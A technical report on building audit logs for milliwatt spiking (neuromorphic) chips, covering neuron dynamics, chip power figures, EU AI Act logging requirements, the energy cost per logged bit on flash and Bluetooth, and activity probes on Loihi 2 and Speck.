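# Audit logs for milliwatt spiking chips

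## How spiking chips work and what an audit log must answer

A spiking chip runs neural networks whose units stay silent most of the time and send each other brief messages, called spikes, when they have received enough input. Engineers also call these chips neuromorphic because their design borrows from nerve cells. The smallest ones can pick a word out of speech or recognise a handwritten digit using about a milliwatt, a thousandth of a watt. An audit log is a record that lets someone other than the operator later establish what a device did and what state it was in. An investigator wants one after a device has failed to raise an alarm or raised a false one.

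Audit logging is a poor fit for spiking chips. A spiking chip saves power by doing almost nothing between spikes, and copying every spike into memory is the kind of work its design avoids. A complete record can use more energy than running the network. Nobody appears to have published an audit-logging system for milliwatt spiking chips, so a designer has to put one together from chip documentation, energy measurements, and methods from sensor networks, neural implants and computer tracing. The methods from those other fields may not work on a spiking chip.

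### One neuron, step by step

Most of these chips use some version of the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It holds a single running number, the membrane potential. Each incoming spike raises or lowers the potential by the weight of the connection it came through. Between spikes the potential drifts back towards rest, which is the leak. When the potential reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a spike of its own and the potential drops, which is the reset. In symbols, for one step of time t:

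V(t) = V(t−1) − leak + (sum of the weights of all inputs that spiked at t)

If V(t) ≥ threshold, the neuron spikes and V(t) becomes V(t) − threshold.

An example neuron has a threshold of 10, a leak of 1 per step and a floor of 0, below which its potential cannot fall. Its inputs are A, with weight +4; B, with weight +5; and C, an inhibitory input with weight −3.

| Step | Spikes arriving | Potential after leak | Potential after input | Result |
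|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 4 | silent |
| 2 | none | 3 | 3 | silent |
| 3 | B | 2 | 7 | silent |
| 4 | C | 6 | 3 | silent |
| 5 | A and B | 2 | 11 | spike; potential falls to 1 |
| 6 | none | 0 | 0 | silent |

At step 5, A and B together add only 9, which is below the threshold. The neuron fires because 2 units remained from earlier steps. The same two spikes would not have made a neuron at rest fire. An auditor therefore can't explain a spiking chip's decision from the input at that moment alone. The record must also include the state of the neurons or enough of the earlier input.

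Real chips vary the recipe. Speck, a vision chip from the Swiss company SynSense, follows the table closely. Richter, Xing and colleagues (2023), in *Speck*, describe a 16-bit potential, 8-bit weights, a leak that subtracts a fixed amount at each tick, and a configurable floor. The user chooses between subtracting the threshold after a spike and resetting to a fixed value. (In the example that choice decides whether the neuron enters step 6 with 1 or with 0, so the setting belongs in the record.)

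SynSense's audio chip, Xylo, instead has a leak with a time constant. In *Micro-power spoken keyword spotting on Xylo Audio 2*, Bos and Muir (2024) set it to 20 milliseconds for every neuron, so about 37% of the potential is left after 20 milliseconds without input. The connections have their own time constants, which in that network double from 20 milliseconds up to 2.56 seconds in the deepest layers. A sound from two seconds ago can therefore still change the output, and a log that keeps only the last half-second of audio would miss it.

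### Events and addresses

A one-bit spike conveys only that a certain neuron fired, so chips transmit it as an address event, a short digital message containing the address of the source. On Speck, the address consists of a channel number, a horizontal position and a vertical position. It doesn't include a timestamp because the chip uses the event's arrival time instead. Events saved to memory are of little use unless a timestamp is added to each one. For Speck's camera, which has 128 by 128 pixels and two kinds of event per pixel (brighter and darker), the address alone takes 15 bits.

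The rest of the chip works only when an event comes in. A conventional image network processes a whole frame, including pixels that have not changed. Speck takes a single pixel event, works out which neurons that pixel feeds, reads the weights, updates those neurons and passes on any spikes that result. Without events, the logic sits idle, and it needs no wake-up procedure when the next one arrives. In the test network Richter and colleagues used to measure power, the first layer has 16 channels and a 5-by-5 window of weights, so a single input event changes up to 400 membrane potentials. The potentials therefore change far too often to copy, which is why logging proposals usually start from events.

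Even a full event record may differ from what the neurons did. *Overview*, the hardware page of Speck's software library Sinabs, describes a "decimator" at the output of each layer in the later Speck 2E. The decimator lets through one spike out of every N, where N is a power of two from 2 to 512, so a log taken after it misses the other spikes.

### Timesteps, asynchronous chips and analog neurons

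Chips with timesteps update all their neurons together, once per step. Xylo, Intel's Loihi chips and IBM's TrueNorth work this way. A neuron adds up everything that arrived during the step and compares the total with the threshold once. Each layer adds at least one step of delay. A log can use the step number as an exact time stamp, and it doesn't need to preserve any order between events in the same step.

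Asynchronous chips have no shared timestep. Speck is the main example in the milliwatt class. An event passes through all nine of its layers in 3.36 microseconds, and each neuron checks its threshold after every input, so the order of inputs matters. Suppose the neuron from the table stands at 3, and A, B and C all arrive within the same millisecond, with no leak in between. On a chip with timesteps, the total is 3 + 4 + 5 − 3 = 9, and the neuron does not fire. On an asynchronous chip, the sequence A, B, C takes the potential to 7 and then to 12, and the neuron fires. The sequence C, A, B takes the potential to 0, 4 and 9, and the neuron does not fire. A log that rounds times to the millisecond can lose the order of the inputs, which determined whether the neuron fired.

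Speck does not escape clocks altogether, because its leak follows a reference tick. On the first Speck that tick came from outside the chip. The Speck 2E can generate it internally, by dividing down the rate of raw camera events, and Sinabs warns that the result is not always accurate. So the leak may run at a pace that depends on how busy the scene is, which nobody could reconstruct later without a separate clock in the log. (The word "asynchronous" also causes confusion here. Loihi and TrueNorth use asynchronous circuits too, as Richter and colleagues list them, yet their networks advance in timesteps.)

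In chips with analog neurons, the membrane potential is a voltage or a current in a small circuit rather than a stored number, and the leak is an actual loss of charge. One example is DYNAP-SE2, a research chip from which Speck's designers took some of their digital circuit templates. Its spikes still travel as digital address events, so a designer can log them as on any other chip, but reading the internal state takes an analog-to-digital converter. A second run on the same input will not repeat the first one exactly, because no two analog circuits are identical and all of them drift with temperature.

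### Which chips run on a milliwatt

Milliwatt spiking chips in use or on sale in 2025 and 2026 include SynSense's Speck and Xylo, BrainChip's Akida Pico, and processors from the Dutch company Innatera. Speck and Xylo have the most useful published figures, because the papers reporting them give the task and state what the measurements excluded. SynSense's own staff wrote both papers.

| Chip | Task | Power while running | Caveats |
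|---|---|---|---|
| Speck (first version) | handwritten digits, as events | 0.47–0.6 mW | leaves out the pad frame; events bypassed the built-in camera |
| Xylo Audio 2 | spotting the word "aloha" | 0.47–0.51 mW | leaves out the audio front end, under 0.05 mW |
| Loihi (first generation) | spotting the word "aloha" | 40–110 mW | leaves out audio preprocessing |
| SpiNNaker2 | not the keyword task's own figure | 390 mW | Bos and Muir took the total from another paper |

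Speck's published half-milliwatt figure excludes the pad frame, the ring of circuits at the chip's edge that drives signals onto outside wires. A log that leaves the chip has to go through the pad frame, and logging would load it more than any other component. A designer who adds the power used for logging to the published figure therefore starts from too low a base.

Bos and Muir ran Xylo more than four times faster than real time, on audio that a simulation had already converted into events, so their power figure is not quite what a device would draw while listening to a room. An event-driven network uses less power when there is little activity, but the chip still drew 0.216 milliwatts with no input, over 40% of its active power.

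BrainChip and Innatera market their chips for the same class of power. As with the two figures above, anyone who wants to use their advertised figures in a budget first needs to know which network was running, at what event rate, and which parts of the chip were measured.

Intel's Loihi 2 and the SpiNNaker machines draw far more than milliwatts, too much for a small wearable. The table shows this for the first Loihi and for SpiNNaker2. They appear later in this report because their probes (the circuits or software hooks that copy activity out of a running network) are better documented than any on the small chips.

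### Audit logs, debugging traces and live telemetry

The same signals can feed three kinds of record.

An engineer makes a debugging trace to find a fault. Since the chip sits on a bench, she can record everything, and the extra power this uses does not matter. The Xylo development kit that Bos and Muir used is typical. It is a board connected by USB to a host PC, with current monitors that take 1,280 readings per second. Nobody else needs to verify the trace, because she made it for her own use, and she can delete it once she has found the fault.

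Live telemetry gives whoever runs the device a stream of current readings, such as battery level, the number of alarms today and perhaps a spike rate. The operator uses these readings to see how the device is doing now, so if the radio link drops for an hour, the next reading is enough.

The person reading an audit log was not there when it was recorded and may have reason to distrust the people who were. If an hour is missing, it might be the hour under investigation. The device has to record the log on its own battery before anyone knows that it will matter, and the log has to show whether someone has altered or shortened it. A trace switched on after the first complaint cannot meet these requirements, and a telemetry archive meets them only by luck. But an audit log can record much less than a trace, because it needs only enough detail to settle the few questions an investigator will ask.

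### The five questions

1. What came in?

The input to a spiking chip exists in several forms: the sound or light itself, the events from the sensor, and the events that enter the first layer. These can differ a lot. For example, Speck's preprocessing stage can crop the picture, mirror it, rotate it by 90 degrees, lower its resolution, merge the events that signal brightening and darkening, and filter noise. The user can also disable individual pixels. An auditor can infer little about what was in front of the camera from events recorded after this stage unless the settings were also recorded.

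2. What did the device do?

The chip's decision is the smallest item to log, needing only a few bits and a timestamp. Xylo's keyword network has a single output neuron, and any spike from it during a sample counts as a detection. Speck reports one of 15 classes, or none, on four pins. The log also needs an entry for what the surrounding device did, to distinguish a missed detection from a correct one that never sounded the alarm.

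3. Which network and weights were running?

The network file on the engineer's computer is a poor record of what ran on the chip, because chips store weights at low precision and the conversion changes the network's behaviour. In Bos and Muir's test, the largest network recognised 97.92% of the target phrases in software and 91.67% after conversion for the chip, or 2 missed phrases out of 96 against 8. Richter and colleagues saw a bigger gap with one of their two training methods, with 94.2% accuracy on a PC and 86.17% on Speck. An investigator who tested the software version would therefore be testing a more accurate network than the one that failed. The log must identify the converted weights, along with the thresholds, leaks and reset settings. If the chip changes its own weights in use, which is called on-chip learning, one entry at installation is not enough.

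4. Was the chip working properly?

A chip can lose information without any sign of it in the output. Sinabs describes a block in the Speck 2E that drops incoming events whenever a layer is overloaded. When a fall raises no alarm, the output doesn't show whether the network misjudged the fall or never received its events. The log should therefore record dropped events, along with supply voltage, temperature, restarts, dead pixels and the accuracy of the internal clock. None of these takes much space, and several are easy to forget until somebody asks for them.

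5. Why did it act as it did?

Internal activity matters here, and it accounts for most of the logging overhead. *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal, 2026) argues that neuromorphic systems resist auditing, and that explaining what a network attended to would mean correlating spikes across millions of neurons at microsecond resolution. That may be right for large systems, but the networks on milliwatt chips are much smaller, with at most 461 neurons in the keyword study and about 11,000 in the Speck benchmark. A digital chip can also often repeat a run. If the inputs, weights and starting state are on record, an investigator can regenerate much of the internal activity afterwards on a bench, where power is not a constraint.

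From the second question onwards, each answer generally takes more resources to log than the one before, except for the input, because raw sensor data can take up more space than everything else. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* lists inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors as the usual contents of logs for ordinary AI systems. A keyword spotter has no equivalent of tool calls. The other items correspond to the first four questions, so an investigator has to reconstruct the "why" as far as possible.

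### What the law requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024, as given on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires systems the Act classes as high-risk to technically allow "automatic recording of events (logs) over the lifetime of the system". The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring after sale and during use. The article specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, including the start and end of each use and the input that led to a match. Other systems must provide traceability appropriate to their purpose, and the article does not mention internal activity. Article 19, as given on activeMind.legal's *Article 19* page, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers,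 the organisations that use a system. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, left the three articles unchanged but postponed their application to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for products under the safety laws listed in Annex I. Systems already on the market before those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

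Medical devices are the clearest candidates for high-risk status among milliwatt devices. Kashif and colleagues mention implantable and portable monitors that detect neural or cardiovascular anomalies, and such a product would be high-risk if medical-device law requires an outside body to assess it. A body-worn fall detector could also be high-risk if its maker sells it as a medical device. A small camera that recognises emotions or sorts people into biometric categories could qualify under Annex III. A light switch that responds to a spoken word almost certainly does not qualify, because under the Omnibus, systems used solely for convenience or user assistance, outside any safety aspect, are not safety components unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

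Two changes in the Omnibus leave the logging duties for some products unsettled. For Annex I products such as medical devices, the Commission may limit individual duties, including Articles 12 and 19, where the product's own safety law already protects people equally well, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases. The Omnibus also moved machinery to a different part of Annex I, so the Act's logging article no longer applies to it directly. The duties for a presence sensor that stops a saw will instead come from new rules under the Machinery Regulation, which must reflect the Act's requirements and apply by 2 August 2028. Anyone who starts designing either kind of device now has to choose the log's memory and power budget before the final text of the duty exists.

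## What a logged bit costs in energy

The power a log uses is the number of bits saved or sent each second multiplied by the energy per bit. Writing 1,000 bits a second at 50 nanojoules a bit, for example, takes 50 microwatts. The energy per bit depends mostly on where the bit ends up. Storing it in the spiking chip's own memory takes a small fraction of a nanojoule, while writing it to a flash chip or sending it by radio takes from a few nanojoules to several hundred.

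That range is so wide because some of the energy used is the same whether a record has ten bits or a thousand. A flash chip needs a certain amount of energy to start any write, and it has to erase a whole block before it can reuse part of one. A radio has to wake up and maintain its connection. A log that saves or sends each small record as soon as it is created uses this fixed energy every time.

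### An example device

An imaginary device makes energy use easier to compare. It is a body-worn detector that sends a command to a stimulator when it finds a certain pattern in the wearer's signals. Every number in the table is an assumption.

| Property | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Power for inference (running the network) | 1 mW |
| Neurons | 1,000, averaging 10 spikes a second each |
| Weights | 100,000, of 8 bits each |
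| Input | 16 channels, with 50 events a second each |
| Decisions | one a second |
| Audit allowance (the power reserved for logging) | 50 µW |
| Energy to write a bit to flash or send it by radio | 50 nJ |

The network produces 10,000 spikes a second. A 32-bit log entry for each spike holds a 10-bit address, enough for 1,024 neurons, and a 22-bit time in microseconds, which restarts from zero every 4.2 seconds. Logging every spike produces 320,000 bits a second. At 50 nanojoules a bit, that takes 16 milliwatts, which is 16 times the power of the network and 320 times the audit allowance.

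The allowance covers 1,000 bits a second, enough for about 31 of the 10,000 spikes. In general, if a bit costs c nanojoules:

bits per second within the allowance = 50,000 / c

Logging the raw input would also exceed the allowance. At 800 events a second and 32 bits each, it produces 25,600 bits a second, which would take 1.28 milliwatts to log. A 64-bit entry for each decision takes only 3.2 microwatts, well within the allowance. Saving one 800,000-bit copy of the weights would use the whole allowance for more than 13 minutes.

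At 1,000 bits a second, the log grows by 10.8 megabytes a day. Over the AI Act's minimum storage period of six months, it reaches about 2 gigabytes.

### From the neuron to the edge of the chip

Storing a spike record takes the least energy in memory on the spiking chip itself. As a rule of thumb, writing a bit to a small on-chip memory takes around a picojoule (a thousandth of a nanojoule), though this varies with memory size and manufacturing process. At that rate, the example device would use about 0.3 microwatts to store every spike. The usual kind of on-chip memory also leaks current whenever it is on, so the designer has to account for that separately. Space is a tighter limit than energy, because the raw record would fill 100 kilobytes in 2.5 seconds.

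On a chip with analog neurons, logging membrane potentials takes a lot of power even before any bits are stored. *An Accelerated LIF Neuronal Network Array* (Aamir, Stradmann and colleagues, 2018) describes a prototype for BrainScaleS, a Heidelberg research system whose neurons run about a thousand times faster than biological ones. Each neuron has a small amplifier that can copy its potential to an output pin. In simulation this amplifier drew up to 127 microwatts, against about 10 for the neuron, and the designers switch it off in normal operation. One such amplifier would use two and a half times the example device's allowance, without counting the converter that digitizes the voltage. A chip that ran at the speed of the wearer's signals could use a slower amplifier, which would probably draw much less. Even so, logging spikes is the better choice on an analog chip.

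To move a bit off the chip, a circuit has to charge and discharge a wire. Each cycle takes C × V² of energy, where C is the capacitance of the pin, the wire and whatever is connected to it, and V is the voltage. With 16 picofarads, the load that Aamir and colleagues estimate for their output pin, and 1.8 volts, a cycle takes 52 picojoules. A serial link needs a clock cycle for every bit and, with random data, has to charge the data line about once every four bits. That makes about 65 picojoules a bit, so the example device's raw record would take 21 microwatts, or 58 at 3 volts. These are textbook estimates rather than measurements, and real pin drivers use more, but the energy per bit is still hundreds of times below the assumed 50 nanojoules.

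The processor that receives the data can use far more energy than the wire. *On-Device Inference versus Wireless Streaming* (Ibrahim, Alkanat and colleagues, 2025, revised in 2026) measured a small heart-monitoring network on a microcontroller with an ordinary Arm Cortex-M33 processor. One inference took 80 milliseconds and used 0.606 millijoules more than the processor used when awake but idle, or 7.6 milliwatts of extra power. On an allowance of 50 microwatts, that processor could work for less than 7 milliseconds in every second, even if staying awake used no power. Waking the processor for each of 10,000 spikes would keep it from ever sleeping, so the events need to collect in a buffer without involving it.

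### Flash memory

Mathur, Desnoyers and colleagues, in *Ultra-Low Power Data Storage for Sensor Networks*, measured the cost of flash while building a storage system called Capsule for battery-powered wireless sensors. Their hardware dates from about 2006. They tested a 128-megabyte chip of NAND flash, the dense kind that memory cards use, and found that the energy of a write followed a simple formula:

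flash chip alone: 13.2 µJ per write + 0.020 µJ per byte

flash chip and processor: 24.5 µJ per write + 0.096 µJ per byte

Dividing by the number of bits shows the effect of the fixed cost.

| Bytes in one write | Flash chip alone | Flash chip and processor |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 415 nJ per bit | 780 nJ per bit |
| 32 | 54 nJ per bit | 108 nJ per bit |
| 128 | 15 nJ per bit | 36 nJ per bit |
| 512 | 6 nJ per bit | 18 nJ per bit |

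Logging a 4-byte record, the size of one logged spike, takes 43 times as much energy per bit as logging a 512-byte record when the processor's energy is included. The energy per bit falls below the assumed 50 nanojoules when records reach about 81 bytes.

Suppose the example device writes each 64-bit decision entry to flash immediately. Each write takes about 25 microjoules, so at one entry a second these entries use 25 microwatts, half the allowance. Collecting 64 entries in memory and writing them together would reduce this to 1.2 microwatts, but the newest entries would spend up to a minute in memory, where a power failure could destroy them. Capsule reduces the delay by letting all kinds of record share one buffer, which fills sooner than separate buffers would. Small writes also waste space on NAND flash, because a page accepts only a few separate writes between erases.

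The processor accounts for most of the per-byte energy in the second formula. Mathur and colleagues point out that a lower-power processor or a better driver could reduce it, so a current design may well use less energy than the right-hand column shows. The fixed energy needed to start a write will not disappear, however, because the flash chip alone accounts for more than half of it.

Neither formula includes erasing, which may use more energy than writing. *Simulation-Based Performance Characterization of Common NOR Flash File Systems* (Loeck, Dietrich and Kulau, 2026) compares three recent chips of serial NOR flash, a more reliable but less dense kind of flash that is common in small embedded devices. The chips take 0.3 to 0.8 milliseconds to write a page of 256 or 512 bytes, and 50 to 300 milliseconds to erase a sector of 16 pages. The paper gives times, not energies. If we assume for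 illustration that a chip draws 30 milliwatts whenever it is busy, the largest of the three would use about 4 nanojoules a bit for writing and 92 for erasing, and another would use 6 and 46. The assumed 50 nanojoules would then be about right for the second of these chips but only half of what the largest needs.

A device charged every night could avoid most of this energy use. Erasing the whole of the largest chip at once takes 90 seconds, while erasing it sector by sector takes almost an hour, so a full erase uses about 36 times less energy per bit. The chip's 128 megabytes would hold 12 days of the example device's log. The device could copy the log elsewhere, erase the chip while charging, and use the battery only for writing.

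The file system can undo that saving. Loeck and colleagues found that LittleFS, a widely used file system for small devices, erases every sector before writing to it, even if the sector is blank. Erasing took about 75% of the time in their write test until they added a check for blank sectors. Another file system, SPIFFS, wrote almost three times as much data as the test gave it. It also had to scan the whole flash, 16 megabytes in their set-up, each time it created a file, so a log that opened a new file for every alarm would waste a lot of energy on searching. Small writes were inefficient too. On the one chip they timed themselves, writing the first byte of a page took almost 20% as long as writing the whole page.

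FRAM, MRAM and some resistive memories also keep their contents without power, and they can overwrite individual bytes without an erase, so they suit small, frequent records better than flash does. But flash costs less per bit of capacity, as Loeck and colleagues note, which matters for a log that grows by 10 megabytes a day. A designer could put the newest few kilobytes in FRAM and move them to flash a page at a time.

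### Bluetooth against inference

A wearable can also send its log to a phone. The heart-monitoring study by Ibrahim and colleagues compares the energy needed to send data this way with the energy needed to run a neural network. Their patch records the heart's electrical signal and sounds, and can either classify them itself or stream the raw data over Bluetooth Low Energy. Classification on a microcontroller's built-in neural accelerator took 0.086 millijoules per inference. At one inference a second, that adds 0.086 milliwatts, much less than streaming added.

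| Data sent | Added power | Energy per bit |
|---|---|---|
| 512 bytes a second | 0.31 mW | 76 nJ |
| 2,048 bytes a second | 1.145 mW | 70 nJ |
| 12,000 bytes a second | 2.64 mW | 28 nJ |

The network's input was 512 bytes, and sending that amount every second took 3.6 times as much power as classifying it. The comparison somewhat favors inference, because the radio figure includes everything needed to run the link, such as waking the radio's processor and maintaining the connection, while the inference figure leaves out the power the microcontroller uses when awake and idle. The measurements also come from two different boards, and four of the six authors work for NXP, which makes the chips on both. The radio figure is still suitable for estimating a log's energy use, because a device that used Bluetooth only for its log could otherwise leave the radio off.

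The study's slowest stream is the most relevant to the example device. It carried 128 bytes (1,024 bits) a second, almost exactly what the allowance should cover. The paper describes this stream's power only as comparable to inference on the accelerator, which suggests about 0.09 milliwatts or a little more, nearly twice the allowance. Sending fewer bits would probably not help much, because the radio already sends only one packet a second at this rate. The measurements at 512 and 2,048 bytes a second work out to roughly a tenth of a millijoule per packet, and much of that energy is probably used for waking up and handling the packet rather than for its contents.

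Sending less often should help more. A 12,000-byte transfer takes 2.64 millijoules, so the allowance would be enough for one every 53 seconds, or about 1,800 bits a second. But Ibrahim and colleagues measured this over an open connection. A device would also need energy to maintain that connection between transfers or, if it switched its radio off, to find the phone and reconnect each time. They argue that sending data in larger batches leaves the total energy used for continuous monitoring about the same. In their measurements, though, a bit took little more than a third as much energy at the highest rate as at 512 bytes a second.

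The device could also send a detailed record only after an alarm, in which case the energy used depends on how often false alarms occur. Ibrahim and colleagues worked through a deliberately pessimistic case in which their network made a false alarm in 10.3% of its 86,400 decisions a day and sent about 12 kilobytes each time. The resulting 8,934 uploads used 23.6 joules a day, an average of 0.27 milliwatts. That is much less than streaming the raw signal would use, but more than five times the example device's allowance. The allowance would cover about 1,600 such uploads a day, again assuming that reconnecting uses no energy.

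### The price of a decision on Xylo

The closest real counterpart to the example device is a controller for deep brain stimulation, a treatment for Parkinson's disease in which electrodes send electrical pulses into the brain. Nguyen, Josephson and colleagues (2026), in *Neuromorphic Energy-Aware Learning for Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation*, trained a spiking network to adjust the pulses in a computer model of a rat's brain. They ran a compressed version on XyloAudio 3, a newer version of the chip used for keyword spotting. The chip drew 0.52 milliwatts and took 315 milliseconds to process one second of brain activity, so each inference used 0.164 millijoules. With no incoming spikes, its power fell below 0.1 milliwatts.

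At 50 nanojoules a bit, the 0.164 millijoules used by one inference is enough to log 3,280 bits, or about 100 spikes at 32 bits each. If even half of the network's 265 neurons spiked once during an inference, logging those spikes would take more energy than the inference itself.

Nguyen and colleagues also projected a power budget for an implant, with 0.52 milliwatts for the network and 0.05 for the stimulation. At that power, a 5-watt-hour battery would last about a year. They left out telemetry, sensing and clocking, reasoning that these would add the same amount to every controller they compared. That is reasonable for comparing controllers, but the budget also doesn't include power for a log. A 50-microwatt log would use as much power as the stimulation and shorten the battery's life by about a month. A 16-milliwatt log of every spike would drain the battery in less than two weeks. If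 the battery could not be recharged, the patient would need surgery to replace it.

### Loihi 2 with and without outside traffic

Both studies support the idea that keeping data on a device saves energy, but measurements on Intel's Loihi 2 chip are less clear-cut. In *Sigma-Delta Neural Network Conversion on Loihi 2*, Brehove, Tumpa and colleagues (2026) ran two networks with and without traffic to and from the board. PilotNet predicts a steering angle from dashboard video and fits on one chip, while YOLO-KP detects drones and needs five. For the runs without traffic, they loaded 100 frames into the chips' memory and replayed them 10,000 times.

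| Network | Off-board traffic | Energy per frame | Latency | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PilotNet | yes | 1.31 mJ | 2.50 ms | 200 |
| PilotNet | no | 1.06 mJ | 1.13 ms | 443 |
| YOLO-KP | yes | 11.73 mJ | 3.20 ms | 176 |
| YOLO-KP | no | 19.89 mJ | 2.86 ms | 197 |

Without traffic, PilotNet used 19% less energy per frame, and its latency fell by more than half. YOLO-KP also became slightly faster, but it used 70% more energy per frame. The paper does not explain the increase.

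Without traffic, average power (energy per frame multiplied by frames per second) rose by a similar factor in both networks, from 0.26 to 0.47 watts for PilotNet and from 2.1 to 3.9 watts for YOLO-KP. PilotNet used less energy per frame because it processed more than twice as many frames per second, but YOLO-KP processed only 12% more. It is unclear why YOLO-KP's power almost doubled when its speed increased so little, especially as the paper describes total power as fairly constant and mostly independent of activity.

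The replayed frames may have contained more movement than the normal test video. In a field trial, where the camera moved more, the share of the input that changed from frame to frame rose from 2% to 13%, and YOLO-KP used 20 millijoules a frame. More movement might therefore have an effect of this size, although the field trial differed in other ways too. Storing and replaying the frames might also have kept more of each chip active.

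These results can't be used to calculate the energy per logged bit on a milliwatt device, because the traffic was video input and network output rather than a log, the power figures cover only the Loihi chips and not the host computer or the Ethernet link, and the chips draw hundreds of times more than a milliwatt. But they show that adding or removing traffic can change the behavior of the rest of the chip, including its speed, a problem that comes up again with probes. Adding a calculated logging energy to a published inference figure therefore gives only a first estimate. The designer needs to measure the finished device with logging on and off, using the same input both times.

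### Does 50 nanojoules hold up?

The table applies the measured prices to the example device. The last column shows what it would cost to log every spike.

| Where the bit goes | Energy per bit | Bits per second within the allowance | Power to log every spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAND flash from Micron, including erasing and reading back | 2 nJ | 23,500 | 0.7 mW |
| NAND flash, 512-byte writes, flash chip alone | 6 nJ | 8,700 | 1.8 mW |
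| NAND flash, 512-byte writes, with processor | 18 nJ | 2,800 | 5.8 mW |
| Bluetooth, at 12,000 bytes a second | 28 nJ | 1,800 | 8.8 mW |
| Assumed for the example device | 50 nJ | 1,000 | 16 mW |
| Bluetooth, at 512 bytes a second | 76 nJ | 660 | 24 mW |
| NAND flash, 4-byte writes, with processor | 780 nJ | 64 | 250 mW |

The lowest figure, 2 nanojoules a bit, comes from a summary in which Mathur and colleagues compare four storage devices, and it is hard to reconcile with their detailed measurements. The chip on which they based their formulas needed about 32 nanojoules to write a bit and read it back, even in full pages and without counting an erase. The other three devices ranged from 46 to 865 nanojoules a bit. A designer who hopes for 2 nanojoules should first measure the chip that will be used.

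An estimate of 50 nanojoules per bit may be too high for a log that stays in flash until someone collects the device, provided the device writes full pages and doesn't erase on battery power. It is a little low for a log that goes to flash first and to a phone later, because each bit takes about 18 nanojoules to write, 14 to read back and 28 to send in bulk, or 60 in all. Mathur and colleagues found that flash used about a hundred times less energy than the radios of their time, and concluded that sensors should store data rather than send it. The gap is much smaller with modern Bluetooth and full packets.

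The claim that logging every spike takes sixteen times as much power as the network depends heavily on the energy used per bit. At 3.1 nanojoules a bit, the log and the network would use the same amount, and at the Micron chip's figure the log would use less. The claim that such a log exceeds the allowance is much more certain. The log would fit only if each bit took less than 0.16 nanojoules, and the most efficient flash in the table uses thirteen times that. A network that spiked less often would help, but at 50 nanojoules a bit, each neuron could spike only about once every 32 seconds for the log to fit.

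Only on-chip memory clearly uses less than 0.16 nanojoules, and the chip's pins use close to that amount. The example device therefore has enough energy to hold every spike for a few seconds in a ring buffer, a fixed block of memory in which new data overwrite the oldest. It doesn't have enough to save every spike permanently, so it needs a rule for deciding which seconds to keep.

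## Choosing where to tap the chip

A ring buffer can hold only what a probe copies into it, and no spiking chip has a probe on everything. Most of these probes are meant for laboratory work, so the designer of a log has to check what each one omits. For a milliwatt device, the most important difference is whether a probe sends every event off the chip or counts events on the chip and sends only the totals. By the estimates in the last section, the example device would use about 21 microwatts to move all its spikes across the pins and 16 milliwatts to store them. Storing one 16-bit count a second would take 0.8 microwatts. The device can therefore monitor far more spikes than it can store, provided that a circuit close to the network counts them.

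### Loihi 2: more neurons than counters

*Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (Wang, Theilman and colleagues, 2025) describes running a model of a fruit fly's whole brain, about 140,000 neurons, on 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips at Sandia National Laboratories. The researchers needed to know which neurons had spiked so they could check the result against an ordinary simulation.

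The team had each neuron they wanted to observe send an extra message to a spike counter, which runs on the small processors built into the chip. They could not have worked out which neuron had fired by copying the messages between the chip's cores. A spike message on Loihi 2 contains the address of its destination, and to save memory the team let many source neurons share one destination entry if they had the same effect on the target. Each chip has 992 counters. All of them keep a total, and 224 can also store a payload, a number that arrives with the spike. With about 11,500 neurons on each chip, one counter per neuron would have covered fewer than one neuron in eleven.

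Wang and colleagues instead gave each core a single payload counter, shared by about 96 neurons. When one of them spiked, the counter added one to its total and stored that neuron's number as the payload.

This works unless two neurons on the same core spike in the same timestep. Suppose neurons 12 and 40 both spike in step 7, and the message from neuron 40 arrives last. The total correctly goes up by two, but ID 40 overwrites ID 12, so the record has two spikes but only one ID. Comparing the total with the stored IDs shows how many IDs are missing, but not which ones.

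In the experiment that used the counters, which stimulated about 20 sugar-sensing neurons, fewer than 0.1% of the names went missing. That result depended on a very quiet network, in which only 0.3% of the neurons were active. If neurons spike independently and a counter receives an average of m spikes per timestep, the share of names it loses is:

share lost = 1 − (1 − e^(−m)) / m

For small m, this is about m/2. The table applies the formula to the fruit-fly network and to the example device, assuming the device's chip has the same kind of counters.

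| Network | Timestep | Spikes per counter per step | Names lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly, sugar experiment | 0.1 ms | 0.0009 | 0.04% |
| Fruit fly, every neuron at 40 spikes a second | 0.1 ms | 0.38 | 17% |
| Fruit fly, every neuron at 40 spikes a second | 1 ms | 3.8 | 74% |
| Example device, 224 counters | 1 ms | 0.045 | 2.2% |
| Example device, 16 counters | 1 ms | 0.63 | 26% |

The first row agrees with the measured loss. Wang and colleagues also ran the network at 40 spikes a second, but with the counters off. Real losses would probably be higher than the formula gives, because neurons that receive the same input tend to spike together. They would also cluster in bursts of activity, when an investigator most needs the names. Assigning neurons that tend to spike together to different counters would reduce these losses.

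### Speck: the monitor bus and the readout layer

Speck has two outputs for activity. One, the monitor bus, carries copies of events from any layer the user has chosen to monitor and from the camera after preprocessing. Sinabs' *Using Readout Layer*, a tutorial for the Speck 2E and 2F development kits, sends 15,001 artificial events through a one-layer network and collects 15,001 output spikes. Input events and output spikes arrive in the same stream, where their layer numbers distinguish them.

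The readout layer counts instead. Each of its 15 channels counts the spikes of one output neuron during each cycle of a slow clock, and averages the counts over the last 1, 16 or 32 cycles. The layer then finds the channel with the highest average and compares all 15 averages with a threshold. It has two kinds of output:

- A class number, which appears only when a channel reaches the threshold.
- A 21-bit value, which appears on every cycle. It has one bit to mark it as valid, four for the leading class, and 16 that the user can assign to the leading class's average, the average of some other chosen class, or a set of flags showing which classes passed the threshold.

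After a missed detection, the 21-bit value is much more useful than the class number, which would be absent. The value shows which class was leading and how far it fell short. At the tutorial's rate of 20 cycles a second, logging the value produces 420 bits a second and uses 21 microwatts in the example device.

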